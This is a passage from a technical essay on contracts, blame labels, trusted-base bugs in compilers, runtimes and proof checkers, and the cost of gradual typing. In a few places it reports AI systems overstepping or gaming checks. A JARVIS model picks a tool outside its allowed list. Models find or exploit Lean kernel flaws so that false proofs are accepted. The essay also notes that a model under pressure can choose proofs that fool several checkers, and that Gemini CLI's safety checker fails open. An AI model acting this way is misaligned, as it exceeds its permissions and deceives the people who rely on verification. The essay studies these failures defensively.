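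Weng and colleagues then checked whether these 1,697 gaps led to actual failures. They ruled out 83% because the bad value could do no harm, for example because a later check stops it. Of the remaining 290, 114 concerned a constraint that would have blocked or narrowed the path to the harm, and these involved 60 distinct mechanisms. The researchers triggered 38 of the mechanisms, and in each case adding the missing constraint to the code stopped the original exploit. This is good evidence that the missing constraints caused the failures. However, the trigger tests used only one model, and other analysts might have expected somewhat different constraints.

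Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has an optional safety checker that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code returns "allow". Two later guards would stop the action if the checker reported an error, but they never receive one. When a forbidden action goes ahead, the failure appears far from the line that caused it. In all five test runs of JARVIS, another agent system, the model chose a tool that was not on the list it had received, without any attacker involved.

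### Reviewing, testing and cross-checking specifications

People can review the specification, which is usually much shorter than the code and proof, and only people can confirm that it reflects what they wanted. But people wrote CLEVER's references, and about half were still arguably wrong. Sosso and colleagues found these errors by having agents try to prove things about the references. Similar mistakes occur in the type declarations that people write for untyped libraries. A reviewer can also agree with every line of the shop's contract without noticing that it omits refunds.

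Tests can show whether a specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Wang and colleagues measured how many mistakes such tests catch by making 943 small changes to sound contracts. The tests detected 81.8% of the changes, but none of the 72 that strengthened a postcondition, because the known right answers came from an implementation that also met the stronger condition. A different, equally correct implementation could later fail that condition and be blamed. In the shop's case D, a test with a legitimate refund would expose the mistake, but someone has to think of that test.

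Models can write such tests too, but the same misunderstanding may then end up in the code, the specification and the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that a model can misjudge the correct output, and asks when generated tests count as independent evidence. Asking a model to judge the specification directly takes less work but is less reliable. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, such a judge missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught.

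Consistency checks compare several descriptions of the same function. Clover, which Wang and colleagues cite, compares the code, its documentation and its formal annotations. Such a check would catch the discrepancy in the square-root function, although a person would still have to decide which description to correct. The check would help in case D if the documentation mentioned refunds while the contract banned negative results. But if the shop's owner wrote the ban into the documentation before the shop accepted returns, the documentation, the contract and `charge` all agree, and the check passes.

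## Failures in runtimes, compilers and proof checkers

When a check on `charge` fails, the blame label can name `charge`, the shop or, in some contract systems, the contract itself. The compiler, runtime and proof checker have no labels, so a compiler bug such as the one in case C is blamed on `charge`. In 2026, people found faults in Lean's runtime, compiled code and proof checker. Lean is the usual choice for AI systems that write proofs.

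### Two bugs around lean-zip

Claude's Lean version of zlib is called lean-zip. Besides the zlib theorem, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* reports proofs that decompression undoes compression for two related formats, raw DEFLATE and gzip. Lean's slides from June 2026 show a revised zlib theorem that replaces the fixed size limit with one the caller chooses.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn about the proofs and give up early. The programmer also removed an optional link to the C version of zlib, which left only code written in Lean.

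The agent mainly used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, on compression and on the code that unpacks five formats, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. The agent also built copies of the program with memory-error detectors and wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

None of this turned up a memory error in lean-zip's own code. The agent, still unaware of the proofs, called it "genuinely one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". This result is good evidence for Lean as a language, which prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs. It is weaker evidence for the theorems, because a fuzzer that watches for crashes won't detect decompressed data that differs from the original.

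The agent found two bugs, and both start in the module that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data. The module passed this number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the size of the file. If a header gave a size of several exabytes, the program tried to allocate more memory than the machine had and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the two sizes first and rejects such a file cleanly.

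A still larger number reached the second bug, in Lean's runtime. To store `n` bytes, the runtime allocates `24 + n`, and it did this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2^64:

```
24 + (2^64 − 1)   becomes   23
```

The runtime allocated about 23 bytes and then read the file into them as if there were room for all of it, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Every version of Lean up to then had this bug, and every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works. A release on 14 April fixed the bug by checking the arithmetic wherever the runtime allocates memory in this way and reporting an out-of-memory error if the arithmetic overflows (Lean, 2026).

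### What a boundary check could have named

Neither bug broke a contract, because nobody had written one for these boundaries. Suitable contracts are easy to state, and the label depends on which one the programmer picks:

| Contract on the file-reading call | Label for an impossibly large size |
|---|---|
| The caller may ask for at most as many bytes as the file has left | Archive module |
| The caller may ask only for sizes that don't overflow the sum | Archive module |
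| The runtime must return a buffer with room for the size requested, or an error | Runtime |

The first contract fits the crash, even though the file's header was false. Programs that open archives receive damaged and hostile files all the time, so a sensible specification of the archive module covers any sequence of bytes and requires the module to reject the bad ones.

The last two contracts both catch the overflow but assign the bug to different components. The function's type allowed any 64-bit number, so the archive module had met the only condition visible to its programmer. This suggests the bug is in the runtime. Lean's repair follows the third contract by accepting any size and returning an error for sizes it can't provide.

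The first contract would have stopped both bugs, because no file has anywhere near 2^64 bytes. It would also have hidden the second bug. Blame would have fallen on the archive module, a programmer would have added the missing comparison, and every other Lean program would still have had a faulty runtime.

Without any of these checks, the damage can appear anywhere in the program. If it changed the price inside `charge`, the next check to fail could blame `charge`.

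### Earlier evidence from compilers and distributed systems

Researchers had found the same pattern long before language models wrote proofs. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its assembly code behaves like the source program, provided the C language defines the program's behavior. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and over three years reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. According to *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011), every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code (case C) for others.

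CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts without proofs, such as its front end, which reads the source program. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the team's finding that CompCert had none of the optimization bugs they found in every other compiler. As of early 2011, six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong code from its development version. Regehr, Yang's doctoral adviser, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions and again found nothing wrong with CompCert. But GCC, which is not proved, failed on only one program in the first million and none in the second, so by then this kind of testing could barely distinguish proved compilers from well-tested ones.

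Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose protocols keep data consistent across several machines. The abstract of their 2017 paper, quoted by Jones (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports 16 bugs, all caused by violated assumptions. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and others invalidated the verification itself. Replying to Jones, Faria (2017) added that the bugs were in the specifications, the layer that connects the verified code to the operating system, and auxiliary tools. Fonseca's team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the part with the proofs, and found none.

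Faults in the connecting layer, the specification and the auxiliary tools need different treatment. A run-time check can blame the connecting layer, because the verified code's assumptions about that layer can serve as a contract, as in the frameworks for linking verified and unverified code. It can't expose a specification that is too weak. The MIT course notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of whether a specification guarantees that a request is carried out at most once. The auxiliary tools include scripts that run the verifier and print its verdict. If such a script reports a failed proof as a success, the program that later runs contains no trace of the mistake.

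### The dispute over libcrux

A mistake of that last kind is part of a recent argument about libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library from the Paris company Cryspen that has a good deal of unverified code around its verified modules. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that the library generated different keys and signatures from the same seed on two different machines. The cause was an unverified substitute routine for a processor instruction that some machines lack. A contract requiring the routine to give the same result as the instruction would have blamed the right code, but only a test on a machine without the instruction would have triggered the check.

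*On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a post from Nadim Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, criticizes Cryspen for fixing the bug without announcing it and leaving a third party to file the security advisory. A Cryspen maintainer asked for the advisory to name the internal package that contained the faulty routine. The post concedes that this was accurate but objects that few users watch for warnings about packages they never installed directly. Naming the internal package helps whoever repairs the code, but users need the name of the package they depend on directly.

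The post lists five further defects, including one at the boundary between verified and unverified code. A verified decryption function correctly returned an error for an invalid message, but the unverified wrapper around it discarded the error and crashed the program. The wrapper's source contained the correct error handling, but it was commented out.

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, gave the maintainers' side a week later. He co-founded Cryspen and had written the faulty substitute, for a code path that his test machines never used. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and wrote that nobody had yet found one in the verified code. He also described HACL\*, an older library with about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source. In nine years its developers had twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often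 found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified support code, little more than 1% of the total.

Symbolic Software replied the same day with three errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs, in a post that calls Cryspen "CE Labs", Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). The simplest error is in a formula that expands a compressed number `x` of `d` bits and rounds the result:

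```
standard:            (3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d,   rounded down
specification:       (3329·x + 1664)    / 2^d,   rounded down

for x = 0, d = 1:    0 by the standard,  832 by the specification
```

The Rust code used the right formula, so a run-time contract generated from this specification would fail on correct results and blame the Rust code, as in case D. The second error is a missing step in the encryption specification, and the Rust code was again correct. The third is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit in one bit.

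A proof checker would normally reject such a lemma, but the build settings made it accept the slow modules without checking their proofs. The project's status file nevertheless listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification before the maintainers merge it, but Symbolic Software reports that no automated process in the project ever switched on the check for slow modules.

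Much of the disagreement is about what counts as verified. Code whose proof the checker skipped is unverified, even if a status file lists it as verified. By that definition, the three errors show that users couldn't tell from the documentation which proofs the checker had examined. They don't show that a checked proof failed to protect the running code, since none of them made the library compute a wrong result. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* puts the checked share of the deployed code for ML-KEM, one of the library's main algorithms, at 58.4%.

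*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen defects in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The paper finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differ greatly in how they document their scope and run their proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (April 2026) examines hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F\* for verification. If that translation is wrong, the proof is about a different program.

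The two sides also argued about conduct. According to flyingpenguin, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes a critic who thought Kobeissi's handling of the matter was neither in good faith nor proportional.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

The libcrux build skipped its proof checker, but a checker that runs can also be wrong. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything, including that `charge` meets its specification.

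On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to a missing check in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the Lean team's account, which says the team had a fix one hour after the report.

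Ordinary proofs couldn't trigger this bug, because the part of Lean that reads them catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. A program had to run inside Lean and hand the definition to the kernel directly. This could realistically happen when a model writes both the proof and its helper programs, or when a project imports a stranger's package. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) adds that the highest levels of some security certifications require formal proofs, and that any evidence from Lean would need rechecking with a repaired kernel. It also quotes de Moura's prediction that "This is going to keep happening".

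Lean had already fixed another kernel bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported further kernel flaws that the company's internal models had found or exploited. Lean lists these in the notes to its 21 August release, along with two faults outside the kernel that could also lead to false proofs: a runtime counter that could overflow and corrupt memory, and a fault in older versions of a third-party library for arithmetic on large numbers. The kernel is itself a program, so faults in whatever it runs on can affect it too.

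In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported another flaw outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a built-in text function with two versions, a logical definition for use in proofs and compiled code that runs. The two versions gave different answers for one extreme input. Lean's optional shortcut `native_decide` settles a question by running compiled code and accepting the result. A proof that combined this shortcut with ordinary reasoning could therefore reach a contradiction, which Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

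Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of this bug within about three hours and made the two versions agree five days after the report. The shortcut already had a poor reputation, and one member of the community forum Lean Zulip (2025) called it "well-known to have soundness bugs".

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz episode, points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

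### What independent checkers add

De Moura's essay recommends separate implementations of the kernel, in different languages, as cross-checks. Someone who doesn't trust one kernel can run the same proof through another, and a disagreement exposes a bug in one of them. The summer of 2026 tested this idea:

| Flaw in Lean | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|
| July: missing check behind the false Collatz disproof | The current version did, but a version one week older accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug |
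| August: answers that depended on the order of earlier comparisons | Yes |
| August: wrong test of whether a term is a proposition | No, it accepted the same false proof |
| August: counter overflow in the runtime | Yes, since it doesn't run on Lean's runtime |

The Collatz disproof had to exploit two different bugs at once. The Lean team concludes that independent checking still works if people keep both checkers up to date. The report of nanoda's bug had come out a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

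This makes it risky to multiply the checkers' small error rates. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand at random, both would accept about one in a million. But anyone trying to get a false proof accepted, including a model under pressure to do so, can choose one that both checkers will accept. Lean warns of this in its notice about the July bug.

Checkers can also share mistakes. The checker lean4lean, which is written in Lean, had the July bug because its programmers had copied that part from the official kernel, but the Lean team believes lean4lean did not have the August flaw that nanoda shared. Lean now has a public "arena" that tests many checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject.

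The checker can also be verified. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) proves parts of a Lean kernel correct, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug. This reduces what people have to trust but doesn't eliminate it, because some checker has to accept that proof too.

### Turning the trusted base into parties

Dimoulas and colleagues gave the contract its own label so that a mistake in the contract wouldn't fall on one of the two components. The same can be done for the trusted base, by listing each item in it with a version and a statement of what it must do. Nobody appears to have built this into a contract system, so what follows is a proposal. When a check blames a verified component, the error report could print the list, and a programmer could test the items on it one by one:

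| Party | What it must do | How to test it after `charge` is blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Produce machine code that behaves like the source | Rebuild with another compiler and repeat the call |
| Runtime | Store and return values unchanged | Repeat the call with a memory-error detector |
| Proof checker | Accept only valid proofs | Recheck the proof with an up-to-date independent checker |
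| Build scripts | Run the checker on every proof | Rebuild from scratch with no proof skipped |

If the −5 in case C disappears when the shop changes compilers, the first compiler is the most likely source of the error. This doesn't prove the compiler is at fault, because changing compilers also rearranges memory and can hide a runtime bug.

Public catalogues of security flaws already treat proof checkers this way. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, the record of the July bug, lists Lean as the product and counts every version before 4.32.2 as affected, along with a preview of version 4.33.0. A list that gave only "Lean 4" or "a recent version" would therefore not show whether a particular proof needs rechecking.

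Lean can print part of such a list, namely the axioms that a theorem's proof assumes. For the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the output included an extra axiom from `native_decide`, a sign that the proof trusted the compiler. For the false Collatz disproof, it showed no axioms. The output never includes the kernel, because every Lean proof relies on it, so someone has to add the kernel, the runtime and the build scripts by hand.

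Some lists of trusted components already exist. Bhargavan's includes F\*, the hax translator, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. A list should come from the build rather than a person's memory, because in libcrux the build settings, not the status file, accurately recorded which proofs the checker had skipped.

The list is also a reason to keep the checks on what `charge` does. The blame theorem makes these checks unnecessary only if the proof and the compiled code are correct. With the checks in place, a forged proof of `charge` or a compiler error leads to a failure labelled `charge`, and the list gives the possible causes.

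These checks depend on the same trusted base as the code they guard, so a compiler that mistranslates `charge` can also mistranslate the comparison with 0. If the checks run in a separate process built with a different compiler, one fault is less likely to affect both the code and the checks.

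## What run-time checking at boundaries costs

Keeping all the checks around `charge` guards against compiler bugs and forged proofs, but some programs run more than a hundred times slower with such checks. Most of the measurements come from languages that mix typed and untyped code. These languages treat types at run time in three main ways, and the choice affects both a program's speed and the information its error messages can include.

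Natural is the strictest strategy. When a value passes from untyped to typed code, the language checks all of its data, including every element of a list, and puts functions in wrappers like those in Findler and Felleisen's contract system. Typed Racket works this way. Transient uses no wrappers. The compiler inserts quick checks inside typed code wherever a value arrives from outside or comes out of a data structure or a function call, and each check covers only the value's outermost shape, such as whether it is a list. Michael Vitousek invented Transient for Reticulated Python, a research version of Python. Under Erasure, the compiler discards the types after type checking, so the running program checks nothing. TypeScript and most other industrial languages erase types this way, and Dafny and Verus erase specifications by default.

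### One program under three strategies

Suppose the shop adds up a whole basket. A typed module, `till`, sits between two untyped ones, and `N` again means "at least 0":

```
library  (untyped)   map(f, list)  =  the list of f(x) for each x in list

till     (typed)     total : (List N, N → N) → N
                     total(prices, rule)  =  the sum of map(rule, prices)

shop     (untyped)   total([20, 5], rule)     where rule(x) = x − 10
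```

The rule is the bad discount from case A. It turns the prices into 10 and −5, which add up to 5.

Under Erasure, `total` returns 5 and the customer pays it. No message appears.

Under Natural, the program stops partway through:

1. When `shop` calls `total`, the language confirms that 20 and 5 are both at least 0 and puts the rule in a wrapper.
2. `total` passes the rule on to `map`. The rule is now moving from typed to untyped code, so it gets another wrapper.
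3. `map` calls the rule with 20 and gets 10, which passes. It then calls the rule with 5, and the inner wrapper rejects the −5. The error names the boundary between `till` and `shop`, where the rule came in with the type `N → N`.

Under Transient, the error comes later and names the wrong place:

1. `total` confirms that `prices` is a list and that `rule` is a function. It doesn't look at the list's elements.
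2. `map` runs in untyped code, which has no checks, and returns [10, −5]. `total` confirms that this is a list.
3. `total` reads the elements to add them up. The 10 passes and the −5 fails.

By then the rule has finished running, so Transient has to work out where the −5 came from. It uses a blame map, a table of the boundaries each function or data structure has crossed. The list came from `map`, so the error names the boundary between `till` and `library`. The library did nothing wrong, and the error doesn't mention `shop`. If `total` had returned the new list without reading it, Transient would not have reported an error.

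Greenman, Lazarek and colleagues give a similar example with real modules in *A Transient Semantics for Typed Racket*. A client passes a list of strings and a comparison function for numbers to a typed `median` function, which passes both to an untyped `sort`. Natural is certain to catch the mistake and names the boundary between `median` and the client. Transient's checks can catch it only if the comparison function comes from typed code, and the error then lists every recorded module that uses that function.

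### What theory says about the labels

*Typed–Untyped Interactions* (Greenman, Dimoulas and Felleisen, 2023) compares the strategies by whether their error reports are sound and complete. A report is sound if it lists only boundaries that the bad value crossed, and complete if it lists all of them.

| | Natural | Transient | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What typed code can rely on | The full type | The outermost shape | Nothing about types |
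| Names only boundaries the value crossed | Yes | No | Yes, because it names none |
| Names every boundary the value crossed | Yes | No | No |
| Uses wrappers | Yes | No | No |

Natural always identifies exactly one boundary, the correct one. The proof relies on complete monitoring, which guarantees that no value crosses between components unchecked.

Transient can blame code that isn't at fault because its blame map stores boundaries by the function's address in memory, not by the path a particular value took. If a receipts module also used the shop's discount rule, it could appear in the report for a sale it wasn't involved in. Transient can also omit code that is at fault, as it did with `shop` in the basket example, because calls between untyped functions don't update the map.

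Erasure passes the soundness test only because its reports are empty and so contain no wrong names. A table in the 2019 paper on complete monitoring that Greenman led marked Erasure as failing. The blame theorem doesn't help rank the strategies either because, according to the 2023 comparison, too many languages satisfy it too easily.

Natural also protects untyped code from mistakes in the types. A typed interface to Racket's long-standing `net/url` library declared that one function would pass a string to the caller's function, but it passes a structured URL. Natural stops the program at that call and reports that `net/url` broke the contract, "assuming the contract is correct". The mistake was in the type, not the library, as in case D. With weaker checks, the caller's function would receive the URL and might fail later, possibly in another module.

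The 2023 comparison includes a theoretical design called Amnesic, which makes the same checks as Transient but adds wrappers that record each crossing. Its error reports are sound and complete. Amnesic may not be practical because its records can grow without limit, but it suggests that good error reports need some kind of wrapper.

### Where the time goes

Natural slows a program by running checks, sending calls through wrappers, and creating those wrappers. Checking one number is quick, but checking a list of a million prices takes a million tests, and the language repeats them each time the list enters typed code. Wrappers can also accumulate, because a function that goes back and forth across a boundary gets a new one each time. In bad cases the slowdown is exponential. The compiler also loses some optimizations, because any value might be a wrapper.

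*Corpse Reviver* (Moy, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-module program that computes the 6,666th prime number. The program represents the whole numbers as an endless stream, in which each item holds a number and a function that produces the rest. If the stream module has types and the main module doesn't, just under 45 million of these functions cross the boundary, and each gets a wrapper and a check. In another program, which builds an index of text fragments, the contract on one function that reads a field took about 70% of the running time.

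Transient makes more checks than Natural, because almost any expression in typed code may need one, but each check takes little time. Its worst slowdowns are usually much smaller than Natural's. It is slower than Natural in programs with a lot of typed code that seldom exchanges values with untyped code, because Natural then has few crossings to check while Transient still checks throughout the typed code.

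These figures for Transient leave out the blame map. Greenman, Lazarek and colleagues built Transient into Typed Racket and measured it with and without blame on 21 programs. The table shows running times for five of them, as multiples of the untyped program's time. The columns for Natural and for Transient without blame show the slowest mix of typed and untyped modules. The last column shows the fully typed program, where the blame map records the most.

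| Program | Transient without blame | Natural, which includes blame | Transient with blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| dungeon | 5 | 15,000 | 75 |
| forth | 6 | 5,800 | 48 |
| synth | 4 | 47 | 220 |
| jpeg | 2 | 23 | 38 |
| morsecode | 3 | 2 | over 250 (stopped after 10 minutes) |

With blame, Transient was 133 times slower on average and 560 times slower at worst, not counting six programs that ran out of time. In 17 of the 21 programs, it was slower than Natural's slowest mix. Earlier tests on Reticulated Python found an average slowdown of only 6.2 times. Greenman and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The earlier tests used small programs, and three of them mostly did arithmetic, where the blame map added almost no overhead because it doesn't track numbers. Reticulated Python also uses the dynamic type wherever it lacks a precise one, and exchanges between dynamically typed values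 don't update the map. In Typed Racket, then, Transient is fast only without blame, and Natural is the only one of the three strategies with reliable labels.

### Measuring every mix of typed and untyped modules

In *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (2016), Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues measured how programs perform while a team is still adding types. Each module in Typed Racket is either typed or untyped, so a program of n modules has 2^n possible mixes, or 65,536 for sixteen modules. They prepared typed and untyped versions of every module in twelve programs, ran each mix 30 times under Natural, and compared its performance with that of the fully untyped program. The table shows six of the programs.

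| Program | Modules | Slowest mix | Fully typed | Mixes at most 3 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lnm | 6 | 1.14× | 0.28× | 100% |
| gregor | 13 | 4.72× | 1.22× | 69% |
| quad | 16 | 56.43× | 13.34× | 3% |
| suffixtree | 6 | 105.27× | 0.72× | 9% |
| tetris | 9 | 117.28× | 0.97× | 25% |
| snake | 8 | 121.51× | 0.92× | 2% |

In four of the twelve programs, the slowest mix of typed and untyped modules took more than 100 times as long to run as the untyped version. Fully typed programs usually ran about as fast as untyped ones, and sometimes faster, because the compiler can use types to optimize. The slow mixes are the problem, because a team adding types one module at a time has to pass through them.

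The program suffixtree, for example, finds the longest text that strings have in common. Adding types to its `label` module first makes it 88 times slower. Adding types to `structs`, `main`, `ukkonen` and `lcs` in turn leaves the slowdown between 99 and 104 times. The program speeds up only when the last module, `data`, also has types, and it then takes 0.7 times its original running time.

Most of the slowdown comes from `data`, `label` and `structs`, which constantly pass values to one another. Adding types to only one of these modules slows the program by a factor of at least 35, but adding them to all three reduces the slowdown to a factor of 5. Adding types to `main` does not slow the program, because `main` only starts the work.

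Takikawa and colleagues concluded that the cost in Typed Racket was not tolerable. If other languages gave similar results, they wrote, "then sound gradual typing is dead". Several later papers play on that phrase in their titles.

### Faster checks

In *Sound Gradual Typing* (2017), Bauman, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues ran the same benchmarks on Pycket, an experimental just-in-time compiler for Racket. Pycket optimizes the most-used paths of a program as it runs, and it also stores wrappers more compactly. It removed more than 90% of the overhead on typical benchmarks, but a program that was 100 times slower would still be about 11 times slower after a 90% cut. According to Moy and colleagues, every system that relied on faster checks still had a worst-case slowdown of at least 10 times.

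Muehlboeck and Tate (2017), in *Sound Gradual Typing Is Nominally Alive and Well*, changed the language instead. In their design every value carries a tag with its full type, so a check only compares tags, however large the value is. The overhead was minimal even on benchmarks that earlier work had found especially hard. But the language has no truly untyped values. Programmers have to declare a separate kind of pair for each combination of types they want to store, for example. The design therefore can't check existing untyped code as it stands, and model-written code in an ordinary language would need rewriting first.

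Static Python, developed at Instagram, lets programmers choose between the two approaches. For an ordinary Python dictionary, the language checks only that the value is a dictionary, and checks each item when typed code reads it. For a special checked dictionary, it checks each item when untyped code writes it, so typed code can read items without further checks. The checked dictionary is faster for typed code that reads a lot, but programmers have to change every place that creates one, and often the code that receives it.

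Lu, Greenman and colleagues report in *Gradual Soundness* that Static Python let Instagram's web server handle 3.7% more requests per second at maximum CPU load. Only hundreds of the server's thousands of modules used the new types, and only dozens used the stricter ones. The 3.7% is a net figure that combines the slowdown from the checks with the speedup from optimizations that the types make possible, so it doesn't show that the checks have no overhead.

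UC Santa Cruz OSPO's *Static Python Perf*, a project page that lists Greenman as mentor, calls a speedup of this kind unprecedented and says there is reason to doubt the number because the code is closed source and even Instagram could not easily repeat the experiment. Four small public programs give some support, running 20% faster on average with shallow types alone and 70% faster with carefully tuned types. Lu and colleagues' formal model of the language exposed 21 significant problems in the implementation, five of which let values break their declared types. Fast checks are therefore part of the trusted base, like the compiler and the runtime.

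### Proving that checks will pass

Moy and colleagues tried to remove checks instead. They reasoned that untyped code may break the rules but usually doesn't. Their tool, scv-cr, tries to prove that the untyped module always respects a contract. If it succeeds, the contract can be removed.

The tool uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on placeholders that stand for any possible value and follows every outcome. To analyze one module, it replaces all the others with placeholders too. If no outcome ends with blame on that module, no real run can either, so the tool removes the checks whose failure would be blamed on that module. The tool needs blame labels to do this without analyzing the rest of the program.

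In one example, a typed module exports a function from integers to integers. One untyped module calls it with 5, and another calls it with the value "false". The tool removes the checks for the module that passes 5 but keeps the check for the other module, and that check fails at run time with the correct label.

On twelve of the standard benchmarks, the worst slowdown fell from 73.6 times to 1.6 times. Before the tool's changes, 46% of the mixes took less than twice as long to run as the untyped program. Afterwards, 95% took less than 1.3 times as long. The average analysis time per mix ranged from 5 seconds to 6 minutes across programs, but a team needs to run the analysis only when the code changes.

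Moy and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. Their tool can't handle Racket's objects, which ruled out eight of the twenty benchmarks. The benchmarks' creators also started with programs that could be fully typed and removed types from them, so nearly every check was bound to pass. Realistic programs contain some errors that certain inputs trigger, and the tool has to keep the checks that catch them.

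The same method would work for the shop. A verifier could prove that a rule that halves the price never turns a valid price negative, and drop the check on its results. It couldn't prove this for x − 10, so the check that catches case A would stay. The verifier would only have to prove this one fact about a rule, which is much easier than proving that the rule gives the right discount.

### Recent compilers and fewer annotations

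*Compiling Gradual Types with Evidence* (Romero, Isla and colleagues, 2025) addresses the pile-up of wrappers. In its compiler, GrEv, every value carries evidence, a record of the types it has to satisfy. When the value crosses another boundary, the compiled program combines the new type with the existing evidence into a single record. If the two can't be combined, as with "integer" and "boolean", the program stops. GrEv was competitive with Grift, the usual reference compiler for gradually typed languages, and sometimes faster. Its speed also varied less across mixes of typed and untyped code. In the paper's rules, a failed check produces an error without a blame label, so we can infer little from these results about the cost of blame.

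Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) show that adding types can slow a program down even when the types are correct. They studied Reticulated Python, where programmers can give a type to a single variable. In one example, a function parameter's value comes from untyped code and goes on to more untyped code. Declaring the parameter an integer adds three conversions, because each value now moves into typed code and out again. One test program ran slower when a type-inference tool supplied types for more than 80% of its variables than it did with no added types.

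The tool TypePycker adds a type to a variable only if the values that reach it come from places that will also have types. Of 41 programs, 32 ran faster this way than with every inferred type added, by more than 5 times in the best case, and six ran at about the same speed.

### Crossings and the share of verified code

These results suggest that, for verified code, the number of boundary crossings matters more than the share of the code that has a proof. This is an inference, because the experiments measured types rather than proofs. The clearest evidence comes from suffixtree, where the six mixes with types in five of the six modules have running times from 0.7 to 103.4 times that of the untyped program.

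Suppose each checked call adds 100 nanoseconds. A thousand crossings would then add a tenth of a millisecond, too little to notice, while the 45 million crossings in the prime-number program would add 4.5 seconds. So a program with one small verified component could be slow if other code calls it in an inner loop, and a mostly verified program could be fast if its unverified parts run once at start-up.

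Specifications often take more time to check than types do, which makes the number of crossings even more important. The autograder's contract, for example, has to copy the whole list before the call and read it again afterwards. But elaborate checks add relatively little time at a boundary where each call already involves a file or a network connection, because the call itself is slow.

The shop could save the most time by changing its pricing rule. Because the rule is a function, the program checks a number going in and a number coming out for every item it prices. If the shop described each discount as data instead, such as an amount to subtract and a minimum price, the verified code could check the description once and do the arithmetic itself. The shop would lose some flexibility, since a model could write only rules that fit the data format.

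It also makes sense to verify modules together if they constantly exchange values, as `data`, `label` and `structs` do in suffixtree. DiVincenzo and colleagues gave similar advice for gradual verification. But larger components make blame less precise. If the shop put the discount rules and the calling code behind a single boundary to save checks, the labels for a bad discount and a negative price would again name the same component, and a programmer would have to use the failed condition to work out which code to examine.

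A team could also run all the checks during testing and none in production. Dart offered this choice before version 2.0, with one mode that checked types and another that erased them. This approach works for mistakes that tests are likely to trigger, but the bad discount in case A could easily get past the tests. The −5 would then first appear in production, with no label attached.

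## Whether blame leads to the bug

Blame tracking can slow a program down a great deal, so its value depends on how often the labels help somebody find the bug. The theorems about blame don't establish how often that happens, because a correctly blamed party may only have passed on a bad value from a module with no contract.

Measuring this properly takes a very large number of debugging sessions, so Lazarek and colleagues proposed in 2021 to simulate the programmer. Their "rational programmer" is an algorithm that uses only the program and its latest error message:

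1. Run the program until it stops with an error.
2. Add types to the untyped module that the error blames.
3. If the type checker now rejects the program, stop, because it has exposed a mismatch between the types and the code. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The search fails if the error doesn't point to any untyped module. By the blame theorem, adding correct types to the blamed module must either expose the mistake or move the blame.

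### One blame trail

The 2021 paper illustrates the search with three small modules:

```
server  (untyped)   neg_abs(x)    =  −x
layer   (untyped)   na_client(x)  =  4 · neg_abs(x)
main    (typed)     expects na_client to return a number ≤ 0,
                    and prints na_client(−10)
```

The function `neg_abs` should always return a number that is at most 0, but it only flips the sign.

1. The program stops because `na_client` returned 40, and the error blames `layer`.
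2. The programmer adds types to `layer`, including the type it expects `neg_abs` to have. The type checker accepts them, since 4 times a number that is at most 0 is also at most 0.
3. The program now stops earlier, because `neg_abs` returned 10, and the error blames `server`.
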